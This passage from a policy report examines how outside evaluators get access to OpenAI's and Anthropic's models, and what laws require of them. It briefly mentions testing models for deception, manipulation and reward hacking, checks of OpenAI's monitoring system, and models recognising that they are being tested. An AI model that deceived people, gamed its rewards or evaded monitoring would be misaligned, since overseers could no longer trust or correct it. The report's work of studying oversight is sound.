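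A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns from employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which OpenAI calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in August, Apollo can look for logs that show the gap, if it has access to them, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

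The rule has a sensible purpose, because engineers can misremember things and a published error would be unfair to the company. It is also better than silence, since readers can learn from a refusal to confirm something. But they might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something about its monitoring, not that the system had been off. How much the rule restricts Apollo will depend largely on how many logs it can search itself.

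METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, sample checkpoints and read records of what the model did. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed to another test of OpenAI's monitoring system, following the summer exercise.

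Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the review in unusual detail. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

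OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good rule for other evaluators to copy, because it lets readers see when a company refuses access. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

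Transluce has editorial control of its public report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users in 20% of tests and a released model did so in 1%, its public report could include only the 1% figure. OpenAI and the committee would know about the worse result and could act on it. But the public would learn little from this pilot about the risks of internal use, which are a large part of the reason for having evaluators inside the company.

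Goodfire's researchers will analyse models' internal activity during training to help find faults and improve alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish findings. This may well make OpenAI's models safer, but thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and it shouldn't count as an outside check on the company.

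### The pledges and the terms

| | Anthropic's pledge | Anthropic's terms, October | OpenAI's pledge | OpenAI's terms, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | METR: close to that of internal risk teams, with three exclusions. Others: more limited | "Employee-like access" | Selected models, data and records, which differ by assessor |
| Talking to staff | Evaluators can speak with employees | METR: Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Not spelled out | Apollo and Transluce: people OpenAI has approved in advance |
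| Publication | Key findings "without editorial control" | METR and middle tier: no veto, but some redactions. Lowest tier: Anthropic's approval | "Editorial independence" | Apollo and Transluce: redactions, whose effect they can describe. Transluce: nothing on internal-only models |

So far, Anthropic has come close to keeping its pledge only for METR. SecureBio needs permission to publish, which is hard to reconcile with what Amodei said about editorial control.

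OpenAI has fallen further short. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She thinks only two of the four assessors can really talk to employees. She considers such conversations useful because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

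OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That seems true of the training records promised to METR and Apollo, which outside evaluators of a finished model don't normally see.

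Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. OpenAI also faced outside pressure at around the same time, when California sued it over its safety practices.

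### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni at the start of October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI told AFP that three safety researchers it had fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Some of the violations involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates models. In a later statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, and declined to publish more details because it generally keeps employment matters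 private.

The three called this a pretext and alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that in his exit call, the company said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

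The public statements don't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can discuss a real safety problem with an evaluator and still break a confidentiality rule that the company wrote. OpenAI's evidence might settle the matter, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked it.

Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI's November agreement with METR suggests otherwise. The chilling effect is harder to rule out, and it matters more for embedded evaluators than for people who only test a model. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who remembers what happened in October may decide not to approach the assessor.

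OpenAI could reduce this fear by letting staff speak to assessors privately, as METR had proposed to developers. Assessors would still have to keep what they heard confidential and confirm it before publishing, so the company's trade secrets would be almost as well protected.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also reviews and approves the individual Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Those are fair grounds for rejection, but a company could also use them to keep out a researcher whose criticism it disliked. Transluce has promised to report access requests that OpenAI declines. Also reporting staff rejections, without naming the people involved, would make such abuse easier to notice.

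The nonprofits mostly don't take money from the companies. METR accepts none, and Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly for its work. Each of the two companies also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Payment alone doesn't necessarily compromise an evaluator, since companies also pay the accountants who audit them. Other business between the evaluator and the company may be a bigger problem. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The evaluators' open letter of September, whose signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, is stricter and calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company.

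Faculty's parent company, Accenture, runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture is a large company and probably doesn't depend on Anthropic, so it may pass Anthropic's test, but it appears to fail the one in the letter. A damaging report by Faculty on Claude could hurt the joint business. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. Faculty could give people more reason to trust its reports by disclosing how much Accenture earns from the partnership.

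Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a report in The Information that thezvi relays. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might still buy it, which makes an impartial assessment of OpenAI awkward. Apollo could face a similar problem if OpenAI became a customer for its monitoring tools. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

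### Six people and a frontier developer

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of established procedure. Krell expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some things unreviewed. But John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

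The Hugging Face investigation provides some evidence for Krell's view. Greater access gave the three researchers more transcripts than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, wrote that the agents' outputs often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

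A team of six can't watch everything that happens at Anthropic, so a report from them that mentions no undisclosed incident would be weak evidence that there were none. But they can check a specific argument in a risk report, trace the evidence behind it and interview the people who wrote it. METR's small team did much of this in 2025, when its questions led Anthropic to correct a claim about how it had trained its model. OpenAI limited METR to one training run, which looks restrictive beside Altman's pledge but may suit a small team better than broader access.

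An embedded team also has time to learn how a company works, which Greenblatt and his colleagues didn't have in six days. METR's stay at Anthropic may therefore become more productive over time, if the company lets it continue. Transluce's six weeks with OpenAI allow little time for that.

METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic omitted important findings, even though METR had the best terms of any evaluator. Readers can't yet compare it with results from OpenAI's pilot programme, which had only just begun. Transluce's six weeks on site run into January 2027.

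## What laws and official codes require

Developers agreed voluntarily to most of the access described so far, and they can offer less next time. As of December 2026, the European Union has an official code that calls for outside testing of the most capable models, but signing it is voluntary. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. California and New York require developers to publish information about their safety practices but don't require outside testing. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require audits nationwide. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on promises.

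An audit may involve much less than a dangerous capability evaluation. Suppose a developer's safety policy requires 50 virology tests before each release. An auditor can confirm from the records that staff ran all 50 and report full compliance without using the model. An outside evaluator who ran the tests again might find that they were too easy to reveal anything.

| Instrument and its state in December 2026 | Must there be an outside test? | What access? | What must developers publish? | What may they withhold? |
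|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (in force for signatories) | Yes, with two exceptions | "Appropriate" access | Summaries of safety policies and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Sensitive commercial information, details that would weaken safeguards |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No | No right of access | Safety framework, results of risk assessments, extent of third-party involvement | Trade secrets, matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
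| California SB 813 (signed) | No | No right of access | Nothing new | No new rule for developers; verifiers may redact their own reports |
| California AB 1405 (signed, registry due by 2029) | No | No right of access | Nothing new; the audit report goes to the company | No duty to publish the audit report |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | No | No right of access | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |
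| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Annual audit from 2028 | Probably what the auditor needs to check compliance | Probably similar to SB 53, with some account of the audit | Probably similar to SB 53 |
| White House accord (signed, voluntary) | Promised, but not enforceable | No enforceable right | No enforceable duty | No legal limit |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Annual audit, plus licensed verification for the largest developers | Records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the work | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Similar to SB 53, with government review of some redactions |

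### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The code of practice describes one way to meet that duty. Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that its testing is good enough.

Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified outsiders, as well as their own staff, test their models. The code allows two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through a full risk assessment. It can also skip it if it started looking early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, though it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

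The exception for failed searches is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, because without it a company could be unable to release a model through no fault of its own. But evaluators may also turn down work because a company offers them too little time. Companies must justify their use of either exception to the Commission's AI Office, so officials can at least ask when the search began and what the company offered.

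The code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access is. Charnock and colleagues say appropriate access can mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods, and they proposed their three access levels as an interpretation of those standards. On their reading, a company could be following best practice by providing only black-box access, even if an evaluator asks for log-probabilities, which would be the state of the art. The code has no clear way to settle such a disagreement. Best practice also depends partly on what companies already do, so they could keep the standard low if they all offered little access.

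The code is more specific about access for a company's own evaluators than for outside ones. Apollo Research points out that adequate access for internal evaluators includes chains of thought and, where appropriate, activations and gradients. Apollo wants the Commission to issue guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access for outsiders.

Outsiders get clearer terms after a release. To help monitor models on the market, companies agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing findings, provided they follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms protect evaluators better than those many have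 negotiated for themselves, but they apply too late to affect the decision to release the model, and the company still selects the evaluators.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Outside evaluators don't have these powers themselves, so one who is given too little time with a model can complain to the Commission but can't demand more.

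### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which third parties took part. The law gives outside evaluators no right to test models, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The disclosure requirement still puts some pressure on developers, because readers can compare what different companies report.

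New York's RAISE Act has similar disclosure rules and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Of the three states, only Illinois requires third-party audits in its frontier law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The law firm describes the Illinois law as otherwise similar to the other two, so its limits on disclosure probably resemble theirs.

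Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to work out, by January 2028, how to designate independent verification organisations, or verifiers, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

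Developers may still have a reason to hire a verifier. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. Verifiers can charge market rates as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year they have to report to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to disclose what they found about any particular model.

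AB 1405 regulates auditors more tightly. From January 2029, only auditors on a public state register may conduct the audits it covers, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and auditors can't audit a company if they have a financial interest likely to impair their judgment. AB 1405 probably covers only audits that check compliance with state law, as in SB 813, so a group like METR could presumably keep testing models without registering.

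Before passing the bill, lawmakers weakened its limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking such jobs for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

### The accord and the FRONTIER Act

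Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A signatory that gave its auditor very little time and published nothing would face criticism but no legal penalty.

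The FRONTIER Act would replace voluntary promises with legal duties, enforced by fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would examine risks from models the company uses only internally, which most pre-release testing misses.

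Verifiers would be entitled to timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The company could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to report any important limit on its access. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't withhold an unfavorable one. The company would then publish a summary and a redacted copy, explaining what kind of material it had removed and why. If federal or participating state officials thought it had removed too much, a Commerce Department official could read the full report and decide whether the redactions were allowed.

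Compliance auditors would have somewhat weaker terms, since a company could make them work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The bill also seems to contradict itself about these audits. One provision gives the government only the redacted report, but another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

Six sponsors from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed compulsory third-party reviews in September.

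One of the main disputes is over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers for frontier transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. That could block the Illinois audits before they start. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also add audit requirements for companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless it passes before then.

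Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have instead proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would avoid having companies pay their own auditors, but the usefulness of the tests would depend on the government's expertise and its willingness to publish what it found.

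### What reaches the public

Many of the duties in these laws and codes are to inform officials. Under the EU code, a company sends the AI Office a report on each model covering its evaluations, their results and the access that internal and outside evaluators had. The public may get only a summary. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but it doesn't require the developers to publish those summaries. The FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports held by the Commerce Department from freedom-of-information requests.

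A company that reports to an authority can include trade secrets it would never publish, and some officials can act on what they read. But other researchers can't check the evidence, and the public can't tell whether officials ignored a warning. Suppose an evaluator finds that a week of fine-tuning raises a model's score on a hacking test from 5% to 40%. The company could report this in full to the AI Office and publish a summary that describes the risk as acceptable. Both documents could be accurate, but a researcher who read only the summary wouldn't know that fine-tuning made such a difference.

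None of these laws or codes requires anyone to publish training methods that enhance a model's capabilities. The American laws would usually let a developer withhold such methods as trade secrets or for public safety, and the EU code allows similar redactions.

None of these laws and codes contains a separate duty to publish negative results. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act come closest, because they require developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments whether or not they find a serious risk. But an assessment can draw on dozens of tests, and a developer could report that it found no serious risk without listing the tests that found nothing or explaining how hard its staff tried to find dangerous capabilities. Outside evaluators who run their own tests have no duty to publish.

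The FRONTIER Act would improve on this for very large developers. A verifier's report would have to describe its scope, its methods and anything that prevented a thorough assessment, and readers would see these details unless the company had grounds to redact them. The bill would also prohibit developers from knowingly creating a false impression in the reports they publish on new models. A developer that publicized a reassuring score while hiding that its test software had failed might break that rule, although the bill protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

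### Whether to fix access in law

Supporters of legal access rights can point to how much voluntary access has varied. An evaluator who asks for more time risks not being invited back, but a legal right would apply even after a critical report. Common rules would also help developers that want to give generous access, since a company that allows four weeks of testing can lose ground to a rival that allows four days. Charnock and colleagues add that agreed standards would leave companies and evaluators with less to negotiate each time.

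Opponents argue that the science of testing is too immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal law depend on methods "that do not yet exist", and that lawmakers would have to create those first. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to AB 1405. Its witness, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to the meeting-summary site Citizen Portal. She warned that a register without standards would lead to poor audits and cause distrust.

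Access rules can become outdated. If a legislature had written an access law in 2023, it might have guaranteed evaluators a chat interface and a helpful-only model. Evaluators would now also want access to the model's activations, to find out whether it recognises that it is being tested. Developers could have refused, arguing that they already met the legal standard.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think licensing solves this problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law and leaving the methods to licensed verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model and campaigns for it, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods because the government could revoke their licences if their work failed. Fathom describes the verifiers as accountable for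 real-world outcomes, but they would answer mostly to the licensing office, because the bill would protect them from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct.

Licensing would still depend on good science. Before granting a licence, the government would have to find the verifier's whole plan adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one outweighed by the model's expected benefits. Capability tests can't measure that balance. If the government set a high bar, it might license nobody, and very large developers wouldn't have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable licence is granted. A low bar could let companies show the public an official approval based on weak tests.

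The immaturity of the science is a strong argument against writing particular tests or pass marks into law, but a much weaker one against giving outside evaluators a right of access. Even without a settled method of measuring deception, it is clear that three days is too short to build a new test, and that an evaluator who can't fine-tune a model will learn little about what someone who stole it could do with it. Uncertainty about which tests work is also a reason to let more people try different ones.

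A law could guarantee a few basics, such as a minimum testing period and access to a helpful-only model, and leave the rest to regulations that officials can update. Apollo's proposal to give outsiders the same access as a developer's own evaluators would also adapt as methods change, because each new internal technique would expand what outsiders could ask for. But a developer could reduce its obligations by testing less thoroughly itself, so the rule would still need to set a minimum level of access.

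## Publishing findings about training that raises capabilities

An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could become has to try to make it more dangerous. If the attempt works, the evaluator learns both what the model can do and how to train it to do so. Take the harmless example of a model that repaired two of 20 faulty programs before extra training and 16 afterwards. The scores are useful to anyone judging the model, but the training method could also help a rival company build a better programming assistant. If the task had been breaking into networks, the method would also be useful to criminals.

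Evaluators who study a developer's own training have the same problem on a larger scale. To explain why a company's models are improving so quickly, they may have to describe the methods that other companies would most like to copy. METR had this problem at Anthropic in autumn 2026. It measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and could publish its conclusions but not most of its best evidence.

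### From a warning to a download

"Publishing the result" can mean releasing anything from one sentence to a working model. Suppose an evaluator trains a model for a week on solved hacking exercises, and the model's success rate against simulated networks rises from 5% to 40%. The table below lists what the evaluator could publish, from least to most revealing.

| What the evaluator publishes | What the public gains | What a misuser gains | What a competitor gains |
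|---|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | A warning, on the evaluator's word | A reason to try | Knowledge that the goal is within reach |
| The scores before and after training | The size of the danger, and a way to compare models | A sense of whether the effort is worthwhile | A target to beat |
| The general method | A way to judge whether the test was serious and who could repeat it | A starting point, with fewer failed attempts | Often most of what a skilled team needs |
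| The training data | The means to repeat the test and find its flaws | Most of the work, for anyone with a model to train | Material for its own models |
| The trained weights | The means to check every claim directly | The finished capability | A model to study and imitate |

Some steps in the table give away much more than others, and which ones do depends on the reader. A criminal who reads that the evaluator used "a week of training on solved exercises" still has to collect and check thousands of good examples, so the training data would probably help them most. A rival frontier developer already has people who can produce data but doesn't know which methods work, so the general method may be worth more to it than everything below it in the table. An evaluator worried about criminals will therefore want to stop disclosing at a different point than a company worried about rivals, and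 a rule written for one concern will suit the other badly.

Evaluators can also publish the resources they used along with the score, while withholding the method. From "5% to 40%, with two engineers, a week and $3,000 of computing", readers can infer that many people could do it. The same rise after six months in a large data centre would be much less alarming. Attackers would learn roughly how much time and money they need, but not which method to use.

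Few people argue for publishing weights trained to do harm. OpenAI, for instance, published findings from the copy of gpt-oss it had trained to be dangerous, but did not release that copy's weights. Most of the disagreement is about the middle rows of the table.

### When disclosure helps the wrong people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb was an idea hazard, because it was dangerous even without a design. An attention hazard arises when someone points out public facts that a would-be attacker had overlooked.

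These distinctions show that even the option in the top row of the table carries some risk. If an evaluator announces that a week of training makes a model much better at breaking into networks, the announcement contains no data that an attacker could use, but it may still persuade some attackers to do that training. Bostrom's paper lists ways information can do harm, but such a list doesn't settle whether to publish. Keeping quiet can also do harm, if the people who run the networks don't learn that they need better defences.

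In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether publishing AI research helps those who would misuse it more than those who would protect against misuse. Computer security researchers have long tended to favour disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers can't assume this works for them, because many harms from AI, unlike most software flaws, can't be patched.

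In their account, the balance depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether defenders can turn it into a solution, and how easily that solution spreads. In the hacking example, these factors can favour either attackers or defenders. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict its fine-tuning service as soon as it hears from the evaluator, and publication a month later does little harm. If anyone can download the model, nobody can withdraw it. Defence then depends on thousands of separate organisations securing their networks, which will take some of them years. The biological case is worse because a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

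The framework fits less well when the worry is that a competitor will use the findings, because a company that learns how to train better models isn't attacking anyone, and there is nothing to patch. Any harm would come from the whole industry moving faster and having less time to make each new model safe.

Paul Christiano took up that worry in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). The question was a practical one for the Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent, which Christiano founded and which had just built agents out of GPT-4 and Claude to see what they could do. He argued that sharing information about what existing models can and can't do reduces the risk from powerful AI overall, even though it may attract more investment. By this information he meant test tasks, results, descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements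 in agent design that were hard to separate from the results.

He argues that people respond better to dangers they understand. He also argues that if nobody works out how much existing models can do with good software around them, the unused ability accumulates, and somebody may later release a lot of it at once. It would be safer for the world to encounter it gradually.

This is a good argument for publishing test results and modest improvements in scaffolding, which other people would soon have found. It is a much weaker argument for publishing a training method that only one company has and that its rivals would need a year to discover. Christiano was also writing when AI agents were weak. The argument that a bit of extra progress in agents does little harm is harder to accept if agents are now speeding up the development of their successors. METR went to Anthropic to find out whether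 this is happening.

### Scores without recipes

No binding norm limits how much evaluators or developers may publish about training that raises capabilities. Current laws let developers withhold trade secrets, and the papers by Bostrom, Shevlane and Dafoe, and Christiano are not binding. In the system cards of 2025 and 2026, developers have generally published scores and outlined their tests but withheld the details of training.

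Anthropic has published more than it had to about the pace of its own research. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, according to thezvi, and in the card for Haiku 5.5 it put the factor at about 1.7. Its risk reports disclose more. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomed the amount of new and sometimes alarming information in it, on the assumption that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

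That assumption is hard for a reader to check, because a company can withhold evidence without redacting anything. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had made no specific redactions that it wanted METR to comment on. But the section relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, all of which Anthropic only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

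A score without a method can also be nearly impossible to interpret. Anthropic reported that its employees were about four times as productive with its Mythos model, and said this was consistent with its own experience. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tries to work out what the claim meant. On one natural reading, the company's AI systems were as valuable to it as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood's author thought a gain of that size very unlikely, but if he had believed it, he would have drastically shortened his forecasts of how long AI progress would take. So the same number could mean that something historic was happening at Anthropic or that staff were pleased with a new tool, and readers had no way to tell which. Anthropic could have made this clear by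 defining "productive", without revealing any secrets.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

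They received a great deal of material, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used computing power and data. They also saw headcounts, staff surveys, counts of merged code, and records of the company's spending on running AI agents. They held about 15 interviews, and two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring acceleration met with them often and did analysis for them.

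METR's access was also limited. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided certain topics. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding, but the check could have helped show how the company was using its extra speed.

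METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

#### The estimate

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index built by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR fitted one trend to the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to those since. The second trend was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer summary that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two.

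The interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models belong in the calculation. It also leaves out uncertainty about the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly anything had changed, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

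Adding models from other developers to the analysis lowered the figure to 1.4, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. METR offered two explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the comparison is misleading. Public data can't distinguish between these explanations.

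METR considered more than the index and judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most but not all of the team agreed with this judgement.

Including unreleased models changed the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes the gap between its figure of 1.9 and the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card to newer models of this kind. The unreleased models also make it harder to dismiss the change as a single jump. Based on released models alone, someone could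 still argue that Anthropic had one unusually good model, Mythos, and otherwise carried on as before.

Outsiders can learn something from public results alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several possible curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. So the claim that progress had sped up didn't depend on METR. But outsiders couldn't see how well the newest internal models were doing or why.

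#### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

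The 80% figure is a subjective estimate that METR called substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on it. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and both could be right about their own teams.

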